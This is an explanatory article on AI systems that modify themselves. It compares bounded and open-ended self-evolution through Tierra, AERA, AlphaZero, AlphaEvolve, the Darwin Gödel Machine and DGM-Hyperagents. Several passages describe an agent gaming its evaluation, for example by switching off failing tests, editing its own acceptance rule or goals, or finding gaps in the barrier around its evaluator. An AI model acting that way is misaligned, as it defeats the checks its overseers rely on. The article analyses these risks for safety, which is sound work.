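# Bounded self-modification and open-ended self-evolution in AI systems

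## How a program can change itself

A computer stores a program's instructions as data, so a program can alter its own instructions. Programmers have used this since the early days of computing. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, rewrites parts of its own code each time it starts to suit the computer's processor. Some AI systems now change their own code, memory or learned parameters to perform better, then keep running and changing in the altered form. In *bounded self-modification*, people outside the system set which changes it may make and what test each change must pass. In *open-ended self-evolution*, the system keeps changing with no fixed end point, and how it improves or what counts as improvement may change too.

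### From one number to a whole source file

Consider a spam filter that scores every email between 0 and 1 and moves anything above 0.80, a threshold stored in a settings file, to the junk folder. Each night it counts the good messages users rescued from junk and the spam they deleted by hand, then moves the threshold up or down by 0.01 accordingly. Nothing else about the program changes. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program likewise used feedback on its performance to adjust its later play. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies such programs as advanced learning systems but does not call them "self-improving", because the learning procedure itself stayed fixed.

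Another program sorts a company's sales records. Its source file includes an editing routine, which opens the file, rewrites a few lines and saves it. The computer runs the new lines the next time the program starts. This program can turn into any other program, including one that deletes the records, whereas the spam filter can only be in about a hundred states, one for each value of its number.

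Both programs use *self-modification*, meaning that each changes a part of itself that affects its later behaviour, whether or not the change helps. *Self-improvement* is self-modification that raises the system's score on a stated measure. The filter improves if it makes fewer mistakes, and the sorting program improves if it still sorts correctly but finishes in eight seconds instead of ten. Somebody has to state the measure, because a faster version may also need twice the memory. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that in general-purpose systems a gain in one area can come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to say that the new version is better overall.

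*Recursive self-improvement* is self-improvement that also makes the system better at producing further improvements. The sorting program would qualify if its editing routine rewrote itself and the new version found useful edits more often than the old one. Adding more of the same hardware does not count, so in Yampolskiy's example, a system that buys more memory of a type it already uses has grown without getting better at improving itself, whereas a system that engineers a faster type of memory has become better at it.

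Access to its own code does not guarantee that a program will keep getting better. Yampolskiy imagines giving an optimising compiler its own source code. Such a compiler translates source code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. To use illustrative numbers, the first pass might make the compiler 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The compiler now runs faster, but it still has only the optimisation techniques it started with.

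### The parts of an AI agent that can change

Most present-day systems that modify themselves are *agents*. An agent is a language model running in a loop: it reads the state of its task, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result, and goes round again until some condition stops it. The software around the model, which turns it into an agent, is the *harness*. Ren and colleagues, who use the word "scaffold" for it, write the agent at time *t* as a pair,

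*A*ₜ = (*θ*ₜ, *Σ*ₜ),

where *θ* stands for the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it outputs, and *Σ* stands for the harness: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They keep a third item out of the pair on purpose. While it works, an agent also carries a passing state, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan, and that state normally disappears when the task ends. A model that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake has improved the draft and left the agent as it was.

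The goal can also change, and so can the *evaluator*, which is whatever scores a proposed change. Both matter a good deal for safety.

| Part | Example of a change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Further training on the agent's own successful attempts | Until another round of training; some systems adjust weights for a single session only |
| Memory | A note that a certain database rejects long queries | Across tasks, until the agent edits or deletes the note |
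| Tools | A new script for reading spreadsheets | As long as the script stays in the agent's library |
| Control code and prompts | An instruction to run all tests twice before finishing | From the next start until someone restores the old file |
| Evaluator | A new marking scheme for the agent's answers | As long as the scheme is in force, and longer in its effects |
| Goal | "Close tickets quickly" in place of "fix the customer's problem" | Depends on where the goal sits |

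Ren and colleagues describe changes to weights as slow, expensive and stable, affecting everything the model does, and changes to the harness as faster and easier to reverse. An engineer can open a prompt file, read the line that the agent added and delete it. Weights can't be read this way. The engineer can restore an old copy of the whole model, but has no simple way to remove just one learned change. Harness changes still call for caution because they can last. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, note that refined outputs last only for the episode and test-time updates to weights last a session, while changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely.

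The last two rows of the table are harder to isolate from the rest of the agent. A faulty evaluator may be easy to replace, but the changes it let through remain in the agent. A goal is often spread across several places. Part of it may be a sentence in a prompt, part a tendency that training has left in the weights, and part whatever the evaluator rewards. Editing any of the three can change what the agent pursues in practice, even if nobody intended to change the goal.

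### One cycle of change

Suppose a coding agent repairs bugs, and its designers let it edit its own harness.

The cycle starts with a proposal. The agent reads the logs of 50 failed repairs and finds that in 30 of them its search tool returned far too many files. It drafts an edit to the search tool so that it lists recently changed files first.

The system then scores the edit. It runs a copy of the edited agent in an isolated environment and gives it 200 bugs for which the correct behaviour is already on record. The old version repaired 120 of them and the new one repairs 131. The evaluator here is a test suite, but it could also be a proof checker, another language model or a person. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators that come with a guarantee of soundness, as a proof checker does, and call the rest "judges". They find that self-improvement has worked best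 where the evaluator is strongest, and that it degrades where nobody can check the answers. An early example of the problem is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. It could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but according to Ren and colleagues its success depended heavily on the user, who in effect served as the evaluator by interpreting the output and pruning the unproductive rules by hand.

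*Objective hacking* is raising the measured score without doing what the designers wanted to measure. For example, if the edited agent had reached 131 by switching off the tests it failed, a poorly designed test suite would have reported the same number.

Then the system applies its *acceptance rule*, the condition a proposed change must meet to be kept. The designers here might require at least five more repairs than the old version made and no failures on a short list of safety checks. The new version made 11 more repairs, so the system keeps the edit if the safety checks also pass. Otherwise, it discards the copy and goes back to the logs. In other systems, the rule is that a person must approve the change. Chen and colleagues sort systems by who validates an improvement: a person may review each change, people may audit the results of automatic scoring and control release, or the system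 may generate, validate and apply its changes with no human review. Nearly all of the work in their survey uses automatic scoring with human audits.

Last, the new version runs. A launcher script stops the old agent and starts the edited one, which drafts the proposals from then on. Some systems also keep the old version in an *archive* of earlier versions from which new ones can branch. The *fixed part*, which is whatever the system is not permitted or not able to rewrite, matters most at this step. In the example, the 200 bugs, the acceptance rule and the launcher sit on a machine that the agent cannot write to. If they were among the agent's own files, an edit could reduce the number of extra repairs required of every later proposal from five to none. Yampolskiy leaves it open whether a recursively improving system needs parts that never change, such as its encoded goals or the module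 that verifies new versions. He compares such parts to stretches of DNA that have stayed nearly identical across many related species.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the *improver*, and they compress the cycle into one line:

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ).

Here *X*ₖ is the thing being modified at version *k*, *Φ*ₖ is the feedback on it, and *I*ₖ is the improver. The subscript on *I* means that the improver can also change between versions. In the bug-repair example, the model that drafts the edits, the scoring and the rule might all stay the same for a hundred cycles. *I* would then be constant, and only the search tool and its neighbours would improve. Self-improvement is recursive only if *I* changes in a way that makes later gains larger than they would otherwise have been.

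### Better agents and better improvers

The best-known argument about where this could lead is older than any working example. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

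Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument in steps in *The Singularity*, and assumes that each machine in the series does what it is capable of doing. Yampolskiy points out another assumption, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next generation. The self-compiling compiler is a small case where this does not hold even approximately. For AI agents, the assumption can be tested by having the old and revised improvers each work on the same starting system with the same budget, then comparing the gains.

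Liu and colleagues report two comparisons of roughly this sort, both on systems that automate AI research. With MetaRSI-v1, the revised improver gained 7.2 points in the second round and the unrevised one gained 4.9. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. This is small-scale recursive self-improvement in the sense defined above, although the budgets did not include the work of revising the improver, and the gain per round shrank for both improvers. With AIDE², three runs of 50 steps for each improver ended at about 0.780 and 0.782, a negligible difference. So a better agent may or may not be a better improver, and two experiments cannot settle what stronger systems would do.

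Most of the commercially important self-improvement happens inside AI companies, where the system being modified is really the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats, which is the cycle described above with people supplying the evaluator. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The 52-times figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the growth from one model to the next is more informative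 than the figure itself.

Results are more mixed outside such well-marked tasks. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) that OpenAI found its agents can now finish without help 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that serves its models. People also still direct the process. At Anthropic they choose the goals and review the code, and this review has become a bottleneck. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people there set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Yampolskiy would call this indirect recursive improvement, since people and AI systems build the successor together and no system rewrites itself alone.

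The acceptance rule in the bug-repair example compares each version only with the one just before it, never version 1,000 with version 1. Changes too slight for any single comparison to catch can therefore add up to *drift*, a gradual move away from the intended behaviour. Anthropic raises a similar worry about its own models. The rare misalignment in today's systems, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intend, could compound as models build their successors, and become more frequent and less well understood. Checks on the first version also do not automatically carry over to later ones. Yampolskiy observes that a proof that a program is safe applies to one particular piece of source code, so a rewritten program needs a new proof.

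## What separates bounded self-modification from open-ended self-evolution

Researchers agree that some self-modifying systems are bounded and others open-ended, but disagree about what separates the two. Some classify a system by which parts of itself it can rewrite, some by what scores the changes, and some only by what the system produces, so the same system can count as bounded in one paper and open-ended in another.

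### Limits that designers build in

Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out to design controllers that would keep learning after they left the lab, for machinery such as robots, cars and power grids. They describe three bounds on such a system. Its mission sets the goals it must reach and the constraints it must respect. Its architecture includes parts it can never rewrite. Its resources are limited, since every real machine has finite processor time, memory, input and knowledge.

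Bounded self-modification differs from open-ended self-evolution mainly in its architectural bound, which limits what the system can rewrite. Nivel and colleagues don't let their system rewrite how it manages its motivations, because it might then escape the constraints its designers imposed. Suppose a factory controller has to keep output high without letting the boiler pressure pass a certain level. If it could edit its own goals, it could easily raise output by deleting the pressure limit.

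Their own design is AERA, short for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. It has a fixed program called the executive and a memory of small pieces of code called models. Each model links a cause to an effect, for example "if a hand is holding a cube and the hand moves, the cube moves too". When AERA observes the cause, it predicts the effect, and when the effect is one of its goals, it makes the cause a sub-goal. The programmers wrote a few top-level goals, called drives, by hand.

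AERA learns when something surprises it. If a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, it searches its recent inputs for possible causes and writes new models that link them to the event. The executive then tracks how reliable each model is:

reliability = *e*⁺ / (*e* + 1),

where *e* is the number of predictions the model has made and *e*⁺ the number that came true. A new model that was right on its only attempt scores 0.5, while an older one that was right 90 times out of 99 scores 0.9. Other things being equal, the executive runs the more reliable models first, and it eventually deletes those that fall too low.

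AERA adds new models without requiring them to pass a test first. Nivel and colleagues argue that no test is needed because new models start with little influence and the system changes by adding and removing very small parts. They concede that the rewrites would be useless in too deceptive an environment. Such an environment could also make a harmful model look reliable.

The prototype, S1, learned to take part in an interview by watching two people hold one. The people appeared as avatars in a virtual room, and S1 received their movements, their words and the pitch of their voices. It started with a few commands, such as grabbing and pointing, some categories of sensory data, and goals such as pleasing the interviewer, which meant getting a "thank you" or a new question. In the first experiment, the interviewer told the other person where to put cubes and spheres. After watching for about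 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns, S1 could play either role without errors. In the second, the pair discussed recycling with a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 started with no grammar. It needed about 20 hours and 8,000 turns, and again made no errors afterwards.

These results come from a narrow setting. The people in the first experiment were two of the system's developers, and the team found no errors when it inspected its own videos. Nivel and colleagues say it was too early to claim that the method scales.

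The boundary around motivation is also less sharp in AERA than in the definition. When too many jobs pile up, the system can lower the priority of some of its drives, or raise the reliability that a model needs to stay in use. The team built this facility, though S1 did not use it. A drive with almost no priority remains unchanged in the code but hardly affects what the system does. Forbidding a system to rewrite its goals therefore does not keep its motivation fixed if the system can still change each goal's priority.

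### A judge that stays fixed

Chen and colleagues use *bounded self-refinement* to mean improving a system against a fixed, external evaluator. They call it convergent and evaluable, meaning that it settles towards a result that others can measure. *Open-ended recursive self-improvement* changes both the system and "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself", with no fixed external standard, and they call it divergent in principle. The bug-repairing agent described earlier is bounded in this sense as long as its edits are kept or rejected based on the 200 recorded bugs. If it could choose which bugs to count, nothing outside the agent would determine what counts as better.

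In their survey, Chen and colleagues classify systems by what they improve and by the degree of human review, described earlier. A system may improve its behaviour in use, its weights through training, its evaluator, or the process of AI research itself. They consider the most consequential combination to be a system that improves its own evaluator with no human review.

They also name two things the axes leave out. First, both axes take the objective as given, so a system that steadily improves against an outdated criterion looks the same as one that improves against a good criterion. Second, the axes classify each improvement separately, so a system that improves its answers, then its evaluator, then its research methods appears in three separate places, with no record that these were stages in its development.

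### Output that stays new and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness by what a system produces, not by how it works internally. The system produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, research papers or successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for this observer if the artifacts are both *novel* and *learnable*.

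Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t* artifacts, and E for the average over chance. The two conditions are then:

- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: for every *T* and all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Novelty means that there is always something later that is harder to predict, and learnability means that seeing more of the past always helps with prediction. A television that shows random static lacks novelty, because a viewer soon learns everything there is to learn about static. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels lacks learnability, because the earlier channels give no clue to the next one.

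A system can be open-ended in this sense for only a limited time. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. They call it *finitely* open-ended because its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. A Go program may keep surprising and teaching a human expert, but an observer who already knew perfect play would never find it novel.

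Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can go on producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. They propose to measure how much an agent has to know to reach a given level of reward, and they call this amount the *bit-equivalent*:

*B*ᵨ = inf I(*θ*; *A*),

where *θ* is the unknown state of the environment, I(*θ*; *A*) is the information about *θ* that the choice of action *A* contains, and inf picks the smallest such amount among all ways of choosing that earn an average reward of at least *ρ*. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the average bit-equivalent of its rewards growing in proportion to time.

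Identifying the best of eight slot machines, for example, takes at most three bits, so the agent can learn no more than that of use, however long it plays. Even infinitely many slot machines are not enough for open-endedness if learning about one gives the agent no information about the others. After 1,000 plays, the average bit-equivalent is at most about ten bits, and doubling the number of plays raises that limit by only one bit. Zhu and Van Roy find an open-ended case that works like an endless row of switches. Each switch adds an unknown amount to the reward if the agent turns it on, and about one in six adds a positive amount. The agent can keep every good switch on while it looks for more, so there is always something useful left to learn. The result also holds when every reward is either 0 or 1, so a score with a maximum does not rule out open-endedness.

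Other authors set stricter conditions. Yampolskiy reserves the term "open-ended self-improvement" for systems that avoid diminishing returns. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts an agent that chooses from an established repertoire with one that can change the repertoire itself, including the rules it uses to decide what matters. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) requires that the mechanism of evolution keep changing and that the system's capacity to adapt grow without limit. Taken literally, the requirement of unlimited growth excludes every program on a computer with finite memory.

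### Four questions about seven systems

These definitions concern different features of a system, and four questions separate them:

- Which parts may change?
- Can the system alter what judges it?
- Is the set of programs it can reach limited?
- Must a new version score better, or only be new?

The answers vary across seven systems. A self-tuning compiler tries combinations of its own optimisation settings and keeps the fastest. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose edits to a program and builds on the edits that score well. The fourth system is an agent that writes and deletes notes in its own memory.

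*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) introduced a coding agent of the same name that rewrites its own code and stores the resulting variants in an archive. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) introduced DGM-Hyperagents, which can also rewrite the procedure that proposes the changes. In the early 1990s, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulation in which short programs copy themselves imperfectly and compete for memory and processor time.

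| System | Parts that change | Can it alter its judge? | Programs it can reach | What a new version must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning compiler | Its optimisation settings | No, a clock and correctness tests decide | A finite list of combinations | Run faster |
| AlphaZero | The weights of its neural network | No, the rules of the game decide who wins | Networks of one fixed design | Nothing; the latest weights replace the old ones |
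| AlphaEvolve | A program for the user's task, not its own code | No, the user supplies the evaluator | Any program for the task that runs within the time allowed | Score well, with some room for variety |
| Agent that edits its memory | Its notes | Often in part, since it decides which notes to keep | One model and one set of tools, with any notes that fit | Usually nothing |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its code, but not its language model | No, coding benchmarks decide | Any program, in principle | Run, and still be able to edit code |
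| DGM-Hyperagents | Its code, including the procedure that proposes changes | No, an outside evaluator decides | Any program, in principle | Run |
| Tierra's organisms | Their own code | There is no separate judge | Any program that fits the simulated computer | Copy itself |

AlphaEvolve differs from the other entries in the column of changing parts because it improves another program and does not change itself. It modifies itself only if someone uses what it produces inside AlphaEvolve or the models it runs on. This is plausible, since Chen and colleagues name it among systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

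The meaning of "No" in the column about judges varies by system. AlphaZero cannot change the rules of Go, but it always plays against itself, so the standard it has to beat rises as it improves. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve calls an evaluation function, written by the user, for every candidate program. The paper also reports that users' first problem statements often do not suit the way AlphaEvolve finds solutions. A user may therefore rewrite the task after seeing early results. This means that the user and AlphaEvolve together can change the evaluator, even though AlphaEvolve alone cannot.

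An agent with editable memory can shift its standards without changing any test. If it saves the note "users rarely check the sources", that may change what it accepts as a finished answer. Tierra has no scoring rule for its organisms to edit, but the conditions for success still change with the population, because an organism's survival depends partly on the others around it.

The column of reachable programs needs care because what a system could become differs from what it is likely to become. Zhang and colleagues point out that hyperagents are written in Python, which can express any computation, so in principle they could become any program. In practice, a frozen language model proposes the edits and each run has a limited number of steps, so most of those programs are very unlikely to appear. A safety argument may depend on either the possible programs or the likely ones.

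*PEPA* (2026), a paper about a robot that sets its own goals, describes a criterion that Adams and colleagues use in artificial life research to judge whether a system runs out of new states. An isolated machine with ten bits of memory and no randomness has 1,024 possible states, so it must repeat a state within 1,024 steps. An organism counts as open-ended if its states, or the rules that govern them, go longer without repeating than they could in isolation. This criterion suits Tierra, where each organism's environment is the rest of the population. *PEPA* argues that a robot would meet the criterion by endlessly generating different goals. But goals such as "walk 1 metre", "walk 1.01 metres" and so on would also qualify, and a robot could pursue them forever without changing its code.

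The last column has many settings between "better" and "merely new". According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked correct programs go back into AlphaEvolve's database, but the ranking also uses methods that preserve diversity, for instance in program length. A short program may therefore survive even if a longer one scores higher. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more permissive and keeps variants that score worse than their parents, as long as they can still edit code, because they may lead to good variants later. It still picks high scorers more often to produce the next variants.

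### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions differ most clearly on AlphaZero. Chen and colleagues' definition makes it bounded because people designed its learning algorithm and the rules of the game determine every result. Hughes and colleagues name its predecessor, AlphaGo, as their first example of an open-ended system because it kept finding strategies that were new to human experts, who could learn from them. Both classifications are correct because the first depends on how the program is evaluated and the second on what observers can learn from it.

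The subtitle of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper calls the system open-ended. Zhang and colleagues use the word to describe how the system explores. It keeps an archive of many variants, including weak ones, and can build a new variant from any of them. According to the paper, the system cannot modify the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents. It evaluates every variant on coding benchmarks, so it is bounded under Chen and colleagues' definition. The paper also cites Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, but benchmark scores are not enough to determine whether the system meets it. That would require measuring how well an observer can predict the next variants.

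Sources also disagree about the facts of DGM-Hyperagents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls it and a related system "fully open-ended" because they can edit their own procedure for making changes. Yet Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, list the evaluator, task data, language model and number of rounds as fixed. The system also cannot change how it selects parents, except in one preliminary experiment. They write that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary" and give hardware, execution environment and objective as examples. They also describe open-endedness as invention without a fixed objective, which their own system does not satisfy.

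DGM-Hyperagents does not fit clearly under Chen and colleagues' two definitions either. It changes the machinery of improvement, which they class as open-ended, but still relies on an external evaluator, a feature of their bounded category. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe open-ended systems more strictly, as closed loops that also modify their own evaluators, and by that description DGM-Hyperagents is bounded.

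### Narrow systems can do harm, and bounded ones can surprise

How much harm a self-modification can do depends on what the changed part controls, and the number of permitted changes is a poor guide to that harm. For example, a controller in a chemical plant might be allowed to adjust only the pressure at which a relief valve opens. It has 100 possible settings, and at the highest ten the tank bursts before the valve opens. DGM-Hyperagents can write any program, but it runs in a container without general network access. The controller can make far fewer changes, but it is more dangerous because its one setting can burst the tank.

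A system limited to a narrow subject can still be unreliable within it. Hughes and colleagues cite researchers who looked for weaknesses in Go programs built on the same design as AlphaZero and found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. The programs had become very strong without exploring every kind of position an opponent could create.

A bounded system can still surprise people. AlphaGo played under fully specified rules and won with moves that professionals would rarely have considered. S1 did something similar on a small scale. It had seen an interviewer cut someone off when time was running out, but it had never seen anyone give unusually long answers to the first questions. When a person later did so, S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, and it interrupted them.

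Even a short list of permitted changes can allow a very large number of versions. A compiler with 40 on/off settings has more than a trillion combinations, so its designers may understand every setting and still have examined almost none of the combinations. Once they set a limit, they know which versions cannot occur, but they still have to find out how the permitted ones behave.

### One line or several scales

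The seven systems can't be placed on a single line from bounded to open-ended, because their order changes substantially depending on which question is used to rank them. DGM-Hyperagents can change far more of itself than the agent that only edits its notes, but the note-writing agent often has more say over what counts as good work. Tierra's organisms are not judged by a score that a designer wrote, but they can never leave the instruction set of their simulated computer. AlphaZero changes only its weights, yet Hughes and colleagues consider its close relative AlphaGo a clear example of open-endedness.

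Liu and colleagues take a similar view. They treat what a system improves and what drives the improvement as independent dimensions, because the same source of feedback can guide changes to different parts of a system. A test suite, for example, can guide changes to a prompt, a tool or the weights. The four questions are also best treated as separate scales, most of which have intermediate positions. AERA, for instance, cannot rewrite the formula for reliability but can change the threshold a model must reach.

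The scales affect one another, and the one for the evaluator affects the others most. A system that can edit its evaluator can also drop the requirement that new versions score better. If it can edit everything except the evaluator, it can't do this directly, but its freedom to write any code gives it more ways to find a gap in the barrier between it and the evaluator. This is a good reason to use Chen and colleagues' dividing line if only one is needed.

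A system can be both bounded and open-ended. DGM-Hyperagents, for example, is bounded in how it is evaluated but open-ended in how it improves. Anyone who claims that such a system is safe because it is bounded therefore has to specify which part stays fixed. An engineer can check whether the agent has permission to write to its test files, but can check whether it is "bounded" only after learning which of the four questions the word refers to.

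## How open-ended self-evolution works and what it does to its tests

Most open-ended systems change by some form of evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that evolution can happen in any medium where things copy themselves, the copies vary, and the variations affect which copies reproduce. A computer can do this by copying a block of memory, changing a few entries at random and applying a rule for which copies survive. Engineers usually write that rule as a *fitness function*, a formula that scores each candidate, for example by how far a simulated robot walks before it falls. Without a fitness function, the programs compete for something scarce, such as processor time, and those that leave the most copies become common.

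### Tierra and its parasites

Thomas Ray built Tierra without a fitness function. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that a simulation with a built-in scoring rule is a dead end because its organisms can never develop standards of success that the designer didn't think of.

Ray wrote the first organism by hand. It was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. The memory had room for 60,000 instructions, or 750 such programs. Each organism had its own simulated processor, and the processors took turns running briefly. Copying was slightly unreliable, so some offspring differed from their parents. A routine called the "reaper" removed the oldest organisms or those that had made the most errors. Without it, Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger, there "wouldn't be any room for anyone else to be born".

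Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so Ray designed a language that tolerates changes better and has only 32 instructions. In most machine code, an instruction to jump to another part of the program gives an exact address. In Tierra, a jump instruction gives a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the processor searches nearby memory for the opposite pattern. A jump marked 0001, for example, leads to the nearest 1110. A program can therefore gain or lose a few instructions and its jumps will still work.

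Tierra's organisms also evolved to exploit each other. They couldn't write in each other's memory, but they could run each other's code. Some organisms soon had no copying routine and used a neighbour's instead. Lehman and colleagues explain that these parasites spread because shorter programs take less effort to copy. Organisms whose patterns didn't match the parasites' escaped them. Other organisms, called hyper-parasites, captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology developed the first time it ran without crashing.

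Ray introduced the write protection so that organisms would not easily disrupt one another. The parasites exploited their neighbours without ever breaking the protection, because it didn't cover the method they used.

He also ran Tierra on a simulated computer for safety. Organisms written in a real computer's machine code might evolve into viruses that would be hard to get rid of because their code would keep changing. To the real computer, Tierra's organisms were only data, like the text in a word processor. The simulated computer was the fixed part of Tierra, which the organisms' mutations did not alter.

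### Why it helps to keep worse versions

Avida is another platform for evolving programs that copy themselves. Its organisms also compete to reproduce, but they run faster if they carry out certain calculations. In one experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, the hardest calculation was checking whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half the populations evolved a way to do it, each with a different program of 17 to 43 instructions.

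Several populations reached the calculation through harmful mutations. In two cases, a mutation halved the organism's fitness, and a later mutation built on the damaged program to complete the calculation. If Avida had kept only improvements, it would have discarded those organisms. The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps weak versions because they may lead to better ones.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

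The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, using a language model rather than random mutation to propose changes. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it tests its changes instead of requiring a proof.

Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent. It could run commands, and its editing tool could only view or overwrite whole files. The system then ran for 80 iterations and produced one new agent in each.

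A round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances, and having many working offspring lowers them, but no agent's chance ever falls to zero. DGM-Hyperagents, the successor system, uses a similar rule, and in *Hyperagents* Zhang and colleagues give the formula:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*α* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *α* is the agent's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and *n* is the number of its offspring that run. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose *m* is 0.40. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.146, while an agent that scores 0.30 and has none gets 0.269. The weaker agent is almost twice as likely to become a parent, because the system has not yet tried to build on it.

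A language model then receives a fixed prompt along with the parent's code, its log from a benchmark task, the solution it produced and the official test results. The model's task is to propose one improvement that would help with coding in general and write it up like an ordinary bug report. The parent makes the requested change to its own code, which produces a new agent.

To save money, the system tests new agents in stages. In SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, agents fix problems in Python projects. A new agent first gets 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. Only an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140, for a total of 200. An agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

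After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent scored higher, 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run. Such a gap is expected when an agent is selected and scored on the same tasks.

The improvements were ordinary engineering. One edit let the agent replace part of a file without rewriting all of it, and many later versions built on that edit. Other edits made the agent attempt a task several times and use a language model to pick the best attempt. As in Avida, the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored below their parents.

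Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system, called ablations, to find out which elements mattered. In one, the original agent made every edit, so the system never used its improved agents to make new ones. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The other version had no archive and always edited the latest agent that could still edit code, so a bad edit made later improvements harder. The full system outperformed both versions on both benchmarks.

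These scores are from 2025 and are weak evidence of what such systems could do with current models. The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The finished agent scored 59.5% when the team switched it to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no further evolution. The original agent scored 19.0% with the newer model, so the harness improvements still helped after the model changed.

Its successors include the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Live-SWE-agent in 2025 and Group-Evolving Agents in 2026. Zhang and colleagues write in *Hyperagents* that these systems, like the original, improve themselves mainly at coding.

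### What DGM-Hyperagents can and cannot edit

The focus is on coding because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code, which wouldn't be true of an agent that gets better at, say, writing poetry. DGM-Hyperagents was designed so that self-improvement doesn't depend on the task being coding. It combines two agents in one program: a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which can rewrite both. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, and it can change that instruction too, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed prompt to propose improvements.

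According to an appendix to *Hyperagents*, the system can edit prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling, the order of operations and the number of calls to the language model. Each round has a time limit. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the rest fixed, including the evaluator and the language model, for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable.

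They tested the system on two tasks besides coding. One was predicting whether AI conferences had accepted or rejected papers. The other was writing reward functions, the scoring formulas used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median scores from five runs on tasks the system had not seen while evolving.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
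| Full system, after 100 rounds | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent kept as it was at the start | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the difference. The starting agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning the right one.

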